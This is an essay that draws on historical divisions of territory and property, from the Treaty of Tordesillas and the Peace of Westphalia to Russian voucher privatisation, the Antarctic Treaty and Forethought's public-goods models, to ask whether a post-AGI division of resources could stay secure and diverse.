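Spain and Portugal had no court above them when they divided the unexplored world in 1494. Columbus had returned from the Caribbean the year before, and both crowns claimed what he had found. The Spanish-born Pope Alexander VI proposed a boundary in the Atlantic that favoured Spain. The Portuguese king preferred to bargain with Spain directly, and in the Treaty of Tordesillas the two crowns agreed on a line about 2,000 kilometres west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal could claim new lands east of it, and Spain those to the west.

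Neither side knew much about what it was giving up, which probably helped them agree, as it helped the oil firms in Wyoming. But ignorance also left gaps in the treaty. Nobody could measure longitude at sea, so the exact position of the line was unknown, and the treaty drew no line on the far side of the globe. In the 1520s, Spanish and Portuguese forces fought over the Moluccas, the islands in what is now Indonesia where cloves grew. Portugal ended the dispute in 1529 by paying 350,000 ducats for Spain's claim. Later measurements showed that the islands were on Portugal's side of the line.

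Spain and Portugal fought no major war over their colonies for well over a century after signing the Treaty of Tordesillas, although Portuguese settlers in Brazil gradually moved far beyond the treaty line. In 1750, the two crowns abandoned the line and mostly recognised the territory each had occupied. Rulers who had not signed the treaty ignored it. According to a well-known story, King Francis I of France asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from the world. The Dutch seized much of north-eastern Brazil in 1630 and held it until 1654.

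The people who already lived in these lands had no say, and conquest and imported diseases destroyed many of their societies. The treaty kept the peace between Spain and Portugal, two Catholic monarchies with similar aims, but did nothing to preserve the far greater variety of societies on either side of the line.

### One faith for each territory

The German princes who made the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 ruled hundreds of territories in the Holy Roman Empire and disagreed about religion as well as land. Their emperor could not be a neutral enforcer because he was a Catholic who had fought the Protestants. The princes agreed that each of them could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his own territory. Subjects who preferred the other faith could sell their property and leave.

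The Empire then went 63 years without a general war over religion, but the settlement left some territory in dispute. Bishops ruled many territories as princes. Catholics insisted that a bishop who became Protestant had to give up his land, and Protestants never accepted this. When the Archbishop of Cologne converted in the 1580s and tried to keep his territory, Bavarian and Spanish troops needed about five years to defeat him and his allies. The peace also gave no rights to Calvinists, although several princes later became Calvinist.

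These disputes were only one cause of the Thirty Years' War, but they made it harder to end. The war began in 1618 with a revolt against Habsburg rule in Bohemia and killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's population. In 1629, when the emperor was winning, he ordered Protestants to return all the church land they had taken since 1552, claiming that he was merely enforcing the Peace of Augsburg. This was a subtle form of the commitment problem, because a party that had grown stronger could impose its own reading of the deal without renouncing it.

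The Peace of Westphalia repaired the settlement in 1648. Church property went to whichever side had held it on 1 January 1624, halfway between the Protestants' preferred date of 1618 and the Catholics' of 1630. Calvinists gained the same standing as Lutherans. On religious questions, the Catholic and Protestant members of the imperial assembly met separately and had to reach agreement, so the larger group could not outvote the smaller. A prince who changed his faith could no longer make his subjects follow him. When the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

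After that, the religious map changed little and all three churches survived, although the Empire's rulers continued to fight over other things. The emperor exempted most of his own lands, and smaller groups such as the Anabaptists had no protection. The right to leave also did little for people who wanted to stay. In 1731, the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants, most of whom found a home only because Prussia was willing to take them in.

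### The Berlin Conference and the scramble for Africa

The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 did not divide Africa, although in the popular account European diplomats carved up the continent on a map and adopted a rule, effective occupation, that rewarded whoever arrived first. The scramble had already begun, according to World History Encyclopedia. The rule formally applied only to new acquisitions on the African coast, much of which Europeans had already claimed. A power that took land there had to notify the others and maintain enough authority to protect existing rights. Sybil Crowe, who wrote one of the early histories of the conference, largely dismissed its legal importance.

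Diplomats settled most of the borders later, in treaties between pairs of powers. In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, the political scientists Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet argue that these borders were less arbitrary than people usually assume. European officials often followed lakes, rivers and the frontiers of earlier African states, which they learned about by negotiating with African rulers.

The popular account is still partly right about haste. Diplomats applied the idea of effective occupation well beyond the coast, which gave governments a reason to send people to the territory they wanted. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. In 1898, a French officer named Marchand reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, with a party far too small to hold it against an army. France argued that his presence counted as effective occupation. Britain had just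 defeated the Sudanese state that controlled the land, so it claimed the land by right of conquest and threatened war until Marchand left.

Even so, the colonial powers were careful with one another. Goettlich (2025) reports in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that European states conquered no territory from each other's established colonies between 1815 and 1914. One data set lists eighteen wars within Europe during that period and none between European empires over colonies. In the previous century, colonial competition accounted for 14 percent of wars between European powers.

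Goettlich attributes the change mainly to shared legal rules. Nationalists in Europe could justify moving a border to unite a people, but Europeans did not think this reasoning applied to colonies, so they had no respectable excuse for taking one from a neighbour. At Fashoda, both governments tried hard to show that they had not violated the other's territory. But France gave way because Britain was much stronger, and it would have had good reason to do so under any rules. The record also covers only European states, so it leaves out the United States' taking of Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898.

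The Berlin agreement also allowed powers to keep their colonies in much of Africa neutral if war broke out in Europe. Some tried. In 1914, while Germany was invading Belgium, the Belgian government ordered its colonial troops not to attack the neighboring German colonies. The attempt failed, mainly because the British government opposed it, and by the end of the First World War Germany had lost all its colonies.

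No African state was invited to the Berlin Conference. Europeans respected one another's borders partly because they saw themselves as members of a civilised community, and they denied the same respect to everyone else. In 1856, the great powers had formally promised to respect the territorial integrity of the Ottoman Empire, but they continued to take its land because they did not consider it civilised. A division among the strongest power holders of the future could likewise be secure for its members but disastrous for outsiders.

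### Land that nobody may claim

Governments have twice avoided a scramble for territory by agreeing not to divide it. By the 1940s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952, Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party that was trying to land at Hope Bay. Under the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, no country has to give up its claim or recognise another's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does in Antarctica, such as building a base, can strengthen its claim.

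The treaty also bans military activity and gives its leading members the right to inspect each other's bases at any time. It has held for more than sixty years. When Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, they kept the war out of Antarctica. But nobody has yet found anything there worth the cost of extracting. The members banned mining in 1991, and changing the ban will become somewhat easier from 2048. The treaty does not settle who would own the land if the freeze on territorial claims ended. Only countries that do substantial research in Antarctica can vote on how to run it, which excludes most poor countries.

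The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter about sovereignty. It bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other part of space by any means, including claim, use or occupation. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes how the prospect of a Moon landing hurried the negotiators. State Department officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before anyone could make them. The American negotiator later estimated that the two superpowers already agreed on 80 percent of the text when talks began in July 1966. They signed the treaty the following January.

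Critics of the Outer Space Treaty said that the superpowers had given up only what neither of them wanted yet. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead part of the way around the Earth. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but the American defence secretary decided that a weapon was in orbit only if it completed a full circle.

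Countries without space programmes had hoped for more from the Outer Space Treaty. Brazil's delegates succeeded in moving a promise that exploration would benefit all countries from the preamble to the first article, but nobody defined what this required. Liberia's president, William Tubman, called for a pause in space exploration of up to ten years, but the space powers went ahead. The treaty also doesn't make clear whether people who may not own an asteroid may own the metal they mine from it. Both superpowers insisted on a right to exploit such resources, and this dispute wrecked a 1979 treaty on the Moon. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they extract. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, so it offers little protection against a state that is about to become strong enough to take the solar system.

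### Safer borders since 1945

After the Second World War, governments tried to secure borders worldwide. The United Nations Charter forbids members to use force against one another's territory, and newly independent countries made similar commitments in regional bodies such as the Arab League. Political scientists call this expectation the territorial integrity norm. It is the largest trial so far of something like settled shares, although no world government enforces it and it protects whatever borders happened to exist.

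Borders were much less safe before 1945. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Countries between two rivals were especially at risk. Such losses have since become very rare, even though there are now about three times as many states and the same risk per state would mean losing one every year. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led alliance drove it out.

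Conquerors also became less likely to keep the land they fought for. Zacher (2001) examined wars over territory since 1648 in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*. Before 1945, about 80 percent of them ended with land changing hands. Between 1946 and 2000, 12 of 40 did (30 percent). Zacher found no case after 1976 of a state successfully expanding by war.

Later research suggests that this success was less complete. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman used fuller data that he had assembled to argue that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. His 2026 book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to a summary by the Dickey Center (2026), a research centre at Dartmouth College,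 states before 1945 often started a war and then occupied a large area, whereas today they more often seize a small area and hope the owner won't go to war over it.

Powers that seize territory sometimes misjudge how others will respond. Argentina's rulers expected Britain to accept the loss of the Falklands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen marines. Britain sent a fleet instead, and about 900 people died. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the value of the land explains few such seizures. States often take territory to be seen taking it, and many attempts may begin with military officers who want to advance their careers.

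Small seizures would matter more in a division that had to last for thousands of years. If a neighbour took 1 percent of an owner's remaining land every year, and no single loss was worth a war, the owner would lose half the land in about 70 years. Owners would need a way to punish small thefts without fighting a large war.

Researchers also disagree about why conquest declined. Fazal attributes much of the decline to the norm, but also mentions nuclear weapons, the Cold War balance between the superpowers, and trade, which lets countries buy resources they might once have seized. Altman thinks states are avoiding war more than they are avoiding conquest. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, similarly argues that the declining legitimacy of war itself explains the changes better than a norm about territory, which cannot explain all of them, such as the disappearance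 of declarations of war.

The wording of an agreement may also matter. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, a study of the past two centuries, finds that the general norm of respect for territory has reduced conflict, mostly through pressure from other states that accept it. But treaties that forbid only taking territory by force are associated with more conflict. The treaties may not be the cause, since governments may sign them mainly where they already expect trouble. Either way, a promise not to use force seems to achieve little unless other states are willing to defend the owner's title to the territory.

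The norm has protected borders better than it has protected governments. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier regime and took no land. The United States did much the same in Afghanistan and Iraq. Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state, so these two occupations count as violent deaths even though the countries' borders did not change. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants different values to survive, because a power holder that kept its whole share but had to accept a neighbour's choice of ruler would add nothing to the world's variety.

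### Weak states behind fixed borders

If fear of conquest keeps rulers competent, we would expect some states to have become worse since that fear receded. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued in *War and the State in Africa* (1990) that this had happened across much of Africa.

In Europe, a ruler who could not raise money for an army risked losing everything. People also accept higher taxes more readily when an enemy threatens them, and governments keep collecting part of the new revenue after the war because the tax offices already exist. Herbst cites the sociologist Michael Mann, who found six large jumps in English state revenue between 1688 and 1815, each at the start of a war. War also gave people with little in common a reason to think of themselves as one nation.

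Most African states became independent without a war, with weak governments and borders drawn by colonial powers. In 1963, they agreed through the Organisation of African Unity to leave those borders alone. When Herbst wrote, no African border had changed against a government's will since the late 1950s. But governments that faced no invasion found it hard to reform their taxes. On average, they got 20.5 percent of their revenue from tariffs, compared with 1.3 percent in industrialised countries, because goods passing through a border post are easy to tax. The tariffs encouraged smuggling and corruption and harmed exporters.

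Herbst concluded that some of these states would stay weak permanently, since no stronger neighbour would ever absorb them. He suggested giving more aid to countries that took in migrants from states with no prospects, or that merged some of their functions with their neighbours'. He did not recommend war, but he warned that African leaders might start wars to strengthen their states. Africa has had terrible wars since, including one between Ethiopia and Eritrea over their border, but the wave of conquest he feared has not come.

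Boaz Atzili, another political scientist, extended the argument, claiming that fixed borders can cause wars as well as weakness. He compared Prussia and Argentina, in periods when states could still lose land, with Lebanon and Congo after 1945. Introducing a discussion of Atzili's book *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors*, Van Evera (2012) explains that fixed borders reduce conflict among strong states, but among weak ones they preserve states that stronger neighbours would otherwise have conquered, and the weakness of those states then leads to war.

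In Congo, then called Zaire, for example, the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko did not need a strong army to protect the country's borders, so he could concentrate on enriching himself. By the 1990s, his government had little control over the east, and fighters responsible for the Rwandan genocide were using the area as a base. Rwanda and Uganda helped rebels overthrow him in 1997, and the war that followed drew in several more countries. None of them annexed any part of Congo, but some armies stayed for years and plundered its minerals. A conqueror who expected to keep the land would have had some reason to restore order there.

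Mobutu's Congo is probably the best evidence that security without rivalry can remove discipline on rulers. Copper and foreign aid sustained Mobutu, much as machines might sustain a future ruler. But it is hard to know how much of Congo's trouble came from fixed borders. The country had also suffered a brutal colonial regime, became independent with only a handful of university graduates, and had a ruler whom the United States and France supported for their own reasons. Botswana had equally fixed borders and plenty of diamonds, yet it became one of the fastest-growing economies in the world.

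The European comparison also overstates the benefits of war, because it is based mostly on the states that survived. The historian Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. If war led European rulers to govern well, it also eliminated roughly 95 percent of their states. Even the survivors did not always benefit. Herbst notes that the Hundred Years' War exhausted both England and France and held back the growth of their governments.

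People in weak states have also gained from what others learned. Average life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa has risen from about 40 years in 1960 to more than 60, largely because vaccines and other medicines spread without conquest. Fixed borders do not seem to stop this kind of learning, though rulers like Mobutu can slow it.

The African record suggests that power holders who don't fear conquest need some other check, though it does not show that they need to fear conquest itself. Many of Mobutu's subjects had no safe way to leave, no real elections and no court to protect them, and foreign governments kept paying him. An agreement to divide territory could avoid the first three problems by guaranteeing people's rights as well as owners' borders. It would also need a plan for a share whose government had collapsed, because neighbours who are forbidden to annex it may still have reasons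 to keep it weak.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the 2022 invasion an outlier, because most recent violators of the norm against conquest have not tried to capture an entire country, but it also describes that norm as crumbling. The American president has threatened to take over Greenland, Canada and the Panama Canal.

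Other governments have defended the norm against conquest more firmly with votes and money than with soldiers. In October 2022, 143 countries voted in the United Nations to reject Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, and five voted against. Many countries imposed sanctions or sent weapons. But no coalition sent an army to drive Russia out, as one had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, because Russia has nuclear weapons. Russia can also veto any action by the UN Security Council. The system therefore enforces borders well against weak states but poorly against the strong states that are supposed to guarantee it.

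Fazal argued early in the war that the norm against conquest might suffer more lasting harm if the world let Russia keep part of Ukraine than if it rejected a Russian attempt to take the whole country. Weak reactions to the seizure of Crimea had probably encouraged the larger invasion. At the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, and most governments still refused to recognise its claims.

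Goettlich doubts that losing the present ban on conquest would leave a world without rules, since even the colonial empires had rules about taking territory. The ban might instead protect fewer states. Great powers could respect one another's borders, and perhaps those of close allies, while treating weaker neighbours as open to conquest. That would still be a kind of settled division of territory, but only the strongest states could rely on it.

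## Would diversity last after the division?

Even if a division protected the weakest owner in the way that the ban on conquest has failed to protect Ukraine, diversity could still disappear. Owners could sell their shares, change their values or suppress differences inside their own borders. The world might also stay diverse but waste most of its resources if owners never contributed to things that all of them value a little.

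### Owners who sell

A woman who wants a long life, a beautiful home and time with her friends needs only a tiny part of a galaxy. Suppose 90 out of 100 equal owners are like her, and each sells 99 percent of her share to the other ten, who always want more. The sellers' value systems would all still exist, but the ten buyers would own more than 99 percent of all resources.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that owners who always want more will end up with most resources, partly because they take bigger risks. Suppose someone offers to swap an owner's land near the Earth for a distant region a thousand times as large, which has a 90 percent chance of being occupied already. An owner who values every unit of land equally should accept, because the region is worth 100 times as much on average, while one who mainly wants a safe home should refuse. If a thousand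 ambitious owners each took a separate gamble like this, most would lose everything, but together they would probably end up with about a hundred times what they gave up.

Impatience reduces an owner's share more slowly. If she sells 2 percent of what remains every year, she has 13 percent of her original share after a century and less than 0.01 percent after five centuries.

The sellers may be happy with these deals, but whether the world is better off depends on what the buyers want. If they want flourishing societies of many kinds, concentration could even help, but if they want copies of themselves, it would be a disaster. Either way, the buyers would be a poor hedge against moral error, since they would all be people who always want more.

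### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried something close to an equal division in the 1990s, when the government gave up much of its industry. Between October 1992 and January 1993, it offered every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles for 25 rubles, about five cents. People could exchange vouchers for company shares at auctions or sell them to anyone. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists whose ideas influenced the programme, reported in 1993 that Russians had collected almost 97 percent of the vouchers. According to the World Bank, the programme had created 40 million new shareholders by February 1994.

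The companies were divided less equally than the vouchers. In 78 percent of firms, workers and managers chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the shares cheaply. The voucher auctions distributed only about 22 percent of a typical firm's shares.

Many people did not keep even this small stake. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* describes a 1994 survey of 1,201 Russians, taken when a voucher cost about as much as a meal at Pizza Hut. Thirty percent had sold their vouchers, 12 percent had given them away and another 12 percent said they would do nothing with them.

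The other 46 percent had invested, mostly through investment funds. galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that the funds collected 23 percent of all vouchers, but their percentage stake in the privatised companies was only about a quarter as large. Some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the money, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*. Even honest funds had little say in how companies were run. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski's *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* surveyed 148 funds and found that insiders still ran the companies.

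Meanwhile, a few investors bought vouchers in bulk. When the truck maker ZIL auctioned 30 percent of its shares, seven large investors took 28 of the 30. The businessman Kakha Bendukidze accumulated enough vouchers to buy control of Uralmash, an engineering company with 34,000 employees. The auction valued the company at about $4 million. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) found in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* that by 2003, 22 business groups controlled about 39 percent of sales among the large firms they studied. The ten largest private owners held 60 percent of the stock market, a higher proportion than in any other country with comparable data.

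Voucher sales were only one cause of this concentration. Some Soviet-era managers used their control of a firm to become its owners. Some of the largest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" scheme of 1995–96, in which a handful of well-connected businessmen bought stakes in major companies. In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Treisman (2010) rejects much of the conventional wisdom about the scheme but agrees that its execution appeared corrupt.

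Russians also sold cheaply because their property was insecure. Boycko and colleagues calculated from the auction prices that all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion. That came to about $100 per employee in manufacturing, compared with $100,000 in the United States. Old machinery could explain only part of the gap. They concluded that investors expected managers, workers and the government to take about 99 percent of the value before outside shareholders received any of it. When President Yeltsin defeated a hostile parliament in October 1993 and property seemed safer, the price of a voucher doubled. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had once hoped that rapid privatisation would revive the economy, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they argue that it leads to massive self-dealing in a country that cannot control its managers.

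Owners with secure shares would probably hold out for more than the price of a meal, but they might still sell before they understood what they had. In 2004, the stake that Mikhail Khodorkovsky and his partners held in one oil group was worth $24 billion, more than twice the highest of these estimates for all Russian industry. However, the estimates came from auctions that had not yet included the most valuable resource companies. The value of a galaxy that no one had visited would be much harder to judge than that of Russian industry.

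Goldstein and Salib expect trade to move resources to capable owners, and some evidence from Russia supports this. In 2002, productivity grew about 8 percentage points faster in firms owned by the big business groups than in firms with other private Russian owners, although Guriev and Rachinsky warn that the groups may have bought the more promising firms or benefited from political connections. But in a 2003 poll, 88 percent of respondents said that all large fortunes were illegally acquired, and 77 percent wanted to revise the results of privatisation at least partly. So concentration can endanger the division, because owners who feel cheated have less reason to respect anyone's share.

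### What it costs to forbid sale

The obvious remedy is to forbid owners to sell. The United States did this on many Native American reservations after 1887, when it divided tribal land among households. Reformers feared that settlers would cheat the new owners, so the government held each plot in trust and barred its sale until an official declared the owner competent or, in principle, 25 years had passed. Congress stopped the process in 1934, which left plots that could be sold next to plots that could not.

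*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) used satellite images to compare neighbouring plots of both kinds. Dippel and colleagues report in their latest summary of the results that sellable plots are 13 percent more likely to have buildings or other development and have 35 percent more land in cultivation. They estimated that the right to sell would add between $156,000 and $762,000 to the value of a 160-acre plot.

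They found several reasons for the difference. Banks lend less against land they cannot sell, and farmers cannot combine small plots into larger farms. Inheritance also divides ownership without dividing the land. If every owner leaves their share to three children, a plot that began with one owner has 243 after five generations, and any of them can obstruct the others. Even land that tribes owned in common was used more fully than the plots in trust.

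But the right to sell also let land pass out of Native American ownership. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, partly because the government sold land it called surplus and partly because individual owners sold or lost their plots once they had full title. According to an article in ICT News, scholars often see the dismantling of tribal nations as the real purpose of the policy. For anyone who wants those nations to survive, a poorly farmed plot that Native Americans still own may be better than one that belongs to someone else.

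A division could allow sales but limit how long they last. Under the biblical law of the jubilee, land returned to the seller's family every fiftieth year, so a buyer paid only for the harvests until then. Under a similar rule, an impatient generation could sell its own use of a share but not its grandchildren's. But a buyer with ten years left would not start a project that takes thirty.

The rules could also cap how much anyone may own, as Alaska's halibut programme does. If a million people each received one share and nobody could own more than 100, at least 10,000 owners would remain, about the lowest number that Forethought recommends based on its models of moral diversity. But a cap needs good records. Guriev and Rachinsky's project had to trace more than 500 intermediate owners to find out who controlled some 1,700 Russian firms.

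### Agreement without force

Diversity could also fade even if all owners kept their shares. People might copy their neighbours' customs, or a good argument might persuade everyone, and after a few generations a thousand owners might all want the same thing.

Some convergence would be progress. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought points out that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If one society legalises it and another observes the results, they may come to agree without either losing anything. But according to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, even liberal pluralists, who accept any freely chosen agreement, would object if competition or the ease with which an idea spreads had left people no real alternative.

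Someone who values variety as protection against error should ask whether the agreement is evidence that the shared view is right. Suppose ten communities consider a moral question with two possible answers that seem equally plausible at first. Each community has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly. If all ten reach the same answer independently, it is 98 percent likely to be right. If nine of them copied the first, it is only 60 percent likely. The ten answers look the same in both cases, so an observer would need to know how each community arrived at its view.

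It would also help to know what people lost by refusing to change. Parents who speak a minority language often raise their children in the majority language to help them get better jobs. Nobody forces them, and each family may be choosing sensibly, but every family that switches leaves the remaining speakers with fewer people to talk to. A language can therefore die even though most of its speakers wanted it to survive. If a moral view spread because dissenters lost customers, its popularity would be weak evidence for it. Even when dissenters lose nothing, people may follow fashion, which is part of what worries Hanson about cultural drift.

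After the division, only severe censorship could stop people from persuading each other. But owners could make mistakes easier to undo by paying for archives and for small communities that keep old ways of life going.

### Kukathas and Okin on the right to leave

Secure borders protect a community's ruler as well as its culture. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a society that would tolerate even very harsh communities, which he imagines as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may live under any authority they accept, including one that denies them most liberal freedoms, as long as they are free to leave.

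Kukathas bases this on freedom of conscience. If a woman believes God wants her to obey her elders, a government that forces her to live more freely makes her act against her conscience. He admits that some communities will treat their members badly, including children. But he thinks a state with the power to correct every community would be more dangerous than any one of them, since it could be wrong about what is good and nobody could escape its mistakes. States have often made such mistakes. For much of the twentieth century, Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families, often believing that they were helping the children.

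He also argues that a person can be free to leave even when leaving would bring great hardship. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought such hardship made the right to leave nearly worthless to those who need it most. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she pointed out that girls in many patriarchal communities receive less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that their role is to obey. A woman who leaves may lose her children, her income and everyone she knows, while the men who make the rules could leave more easily but have little reason to.

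Okin added that leaders listen to members who might leave, so people who can't leave also have less influence over the rules. And many women want to stay in their religion and be treated fairly, without having to choose between the two.

Property can matter as much as schooling. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony for joining another church had no claim to its property. Hutterites own everything in common, so the men left with nothing from their years of work. Under Drexler's Inheritance Day, each would have started with his own share but could have signed it over to the colony. A division could prevent this by making part of every share impossible to give away.

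A settled share would also give rulers more than Kukathas offers them. In his account, communities have no right to survive, so one that drives its members away may collapse. A ruler with a settled share would keep its resources even if members left.

### Rules for every share

If Okin is right, a right to leave isn't enough by itself. A division could also ban killing, torture and slavery, and put the border crossings under officials the local ruler doesn't control. It could guarantee everyone a yearly private conversation with an outsider, enough money to start again elsewhere, and a place that has to accept them. Followers of most religions and philosophies could obey these rules without giving up their way of life.

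Schooling is harder because people can't choose a life they have never heard of, but learning about other lives may change a community. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, partly because high school would expose them to values that threatened the community.

If compulsory schooling raised the proportion of children who leave their community from 10 percent to 30 percent, a community with five children per couple would still grow by 75 percent each generation, but one with two children per couple would lose half its members in two generations. A rule that treats both communities identically could therefore let one thrive while the other disappears. Rawls accepted that no society has room for every way of life, and a divided world wouldn't have room for all of them either.

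Still, a rule that lets people choose doesn't tell them what to choose. A monastery can last for centuries under such a rule if it keeps attracting recruits, but a community that survives only by keeping people ignorant would probably die out. That is a smaller loss for those who support pluralism because they doubt anyone knows the best values, since the community was preventing its own members from acting on such doubts.

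Enforcement could undermine this distinction. *Mapping Positive Visions* warns that the line between preventing domination and imposing values is already contested, and may be harder to draw when the intervener is far more capable than the community. An AI inspector that could answer every question better than a village's elders might end up running the village. The survey adds that digital minds and very long journeys complicate the idea of leaving a society. A ruler could let one copy of a mind go and keep another, or a refugee could arrive to find that the free society she set out for had changed during her journey.

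An owner could also create minds that want only to serve him. They would have a right to leave but would never use it. Preventing this would require rules about what kinds of minds people may make, which would bring the division closer to a single view of what is good.

### What everyone values a little

Even a world of free and varied communities could neglect things that all of them want. Forethought calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Ending poverty in distant countries is an example. When one person donates, a neighbour who also cares about the poor is just as pleased with the result without spending anything.

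Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it either for private projects, such as simulations of themselves, or for something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values using their own galaxy for private projects at 1,000, and values any galaxy used for the shared good at 1, whoever owns it. They don't care about one another's private projects.

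If all the owners pursue private projects, each gets 1,000. If they all contribute to the shared good, a million galaxies go to it and each gets 1,000,000, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards. But an owner who returns to private projects while the others keep contributing gets 1,000 from her own galaxy and 999,999 from theirs, which is 999 more than if she had contributed. She gains the same 999 however many others contribute, so without an enforceable agreement nobody contributes.

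In this example, an agreement benefits the owners only if more than 1,000 equal owners take part. A sole ruler would devote everything to private projects. Sales could have nearly the same effect if a few ambitious buyers ended up owning everything. If there were only 500 such owners, each galaxy an owner devoted to private projects would be worth 1,000 to her. Under an agreement, she would get 500 galaxies of the shared good for each galaxy she contributed, worth only 500 to her. The owners would then prefer to devote everything to private projects, even if they could enforce any contract they liked.

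That is why Forethought wants power spread widely. But a second example shows that spreading power isn't enough. In it, total wealth is $100 trillion, and people want some basic goods first, then private projects, which they value 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
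| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Forethought therefore opposes both a world where individuals fully control their resources and one with millions of independent governments that nobody can compel to contribute. Suppose the million galaxy owners lived under 2,000 governments, with 500 owners each. Each government could tax its own citizens, but they would vote against the tax, because 500 contributors are too few to make the shared good worthwhile. The governments would have to act together, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

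### Why contracts may not be enough

Owners might sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person could block the deal. Even if each of a million owners were 99.999 percent likely to sign, the chance that all of them would sign would be less than 0.01 percent.

A contract that needs signatures from only 90 percent of people can take effect despite a few refusals, but people may be tempted to refuse and hope that enough others sign. In an appendix, Forethought models 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 percent as much as private projects, and finds that such a contract would succeed about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001 percent as much, the chance of success falls to 0.001 percent, even though a successful contract would give each signer a benefit worth $900 for $1.

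Better technology might make this worse. Someone who expected such a contract could alter her mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would see no point in asking her to pay, and the others would fund what she used to want. But everyone else would have the same reason to do this, and then nobody would be left to pay.

Forethought mentions one speculative way to avoid free-riding without a government. Under "evidential cooperation in large worlds", a person treats her own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. If she funds the shared good, she can expect them to do so too, so even a dictator might contribute. But this works only for people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice and believe that enough minds reason as they do.

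Forethought currently prefers taxation. A government that can tax every owner also threatens their shares, but the tax could be small. In the first example, a 1 percent tax would leave each owner with 990 from private projects and add 10,000 from the shared good, for a total about eleven times what they would get without the tax. A treaty could permanently cap the tax at such a low rate and still achieve a large gain.

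Some owners would pay for things they don't value, and a majority might choose badly, for example by funding excessive punishment of wrongdoers or leaving huge regions of space empty. People might also prefer a narrower cause to the most widely shared one. Forethought imagines a billion nationalists among 10 billion people, each valuing a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as the universal good. The nationalists would get ten times as much from cooperating with one another as from joining everyone else.

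### When the result fails

The case for spreading power and coordinating depends on how people trade off private goods against shared ones. Many people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If future owners each spent 5 percent of their resources on shared goods whatever the price, shared goods would get 5 percent of all resources however many owners there were, and coordination would not increase that share.

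Spreading power can even reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 2,000 units of resources, and everyone wants one unit for themselves and would spend the rest on the shared good. A sole ruler would spend 1,999 units on it. A thousand equal owners would first take one unit each, leaving 1,000 for the shared good. Coordination would not change this if they cared too little about the shared good to give up their own unit for it.

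Between these cases are owners whose private wants become gradually less urgent as they get richer. In Forethought's most detailed examples of this kind, many coordinated owners spend at least as much on shared goods as a single ruler would, but many uncoordinated ones may spend less. Coordination did no harm in any of the cases Forethought checked, but spreading power sometimes did.

Large gains from a deal also depend on owners sharing some values and differing in others, which seems the most likely situation in a plural world. If all owners wanted only the same things, they would fund them without a deal, and if they had no aims in common, there would be nothing to fund together.

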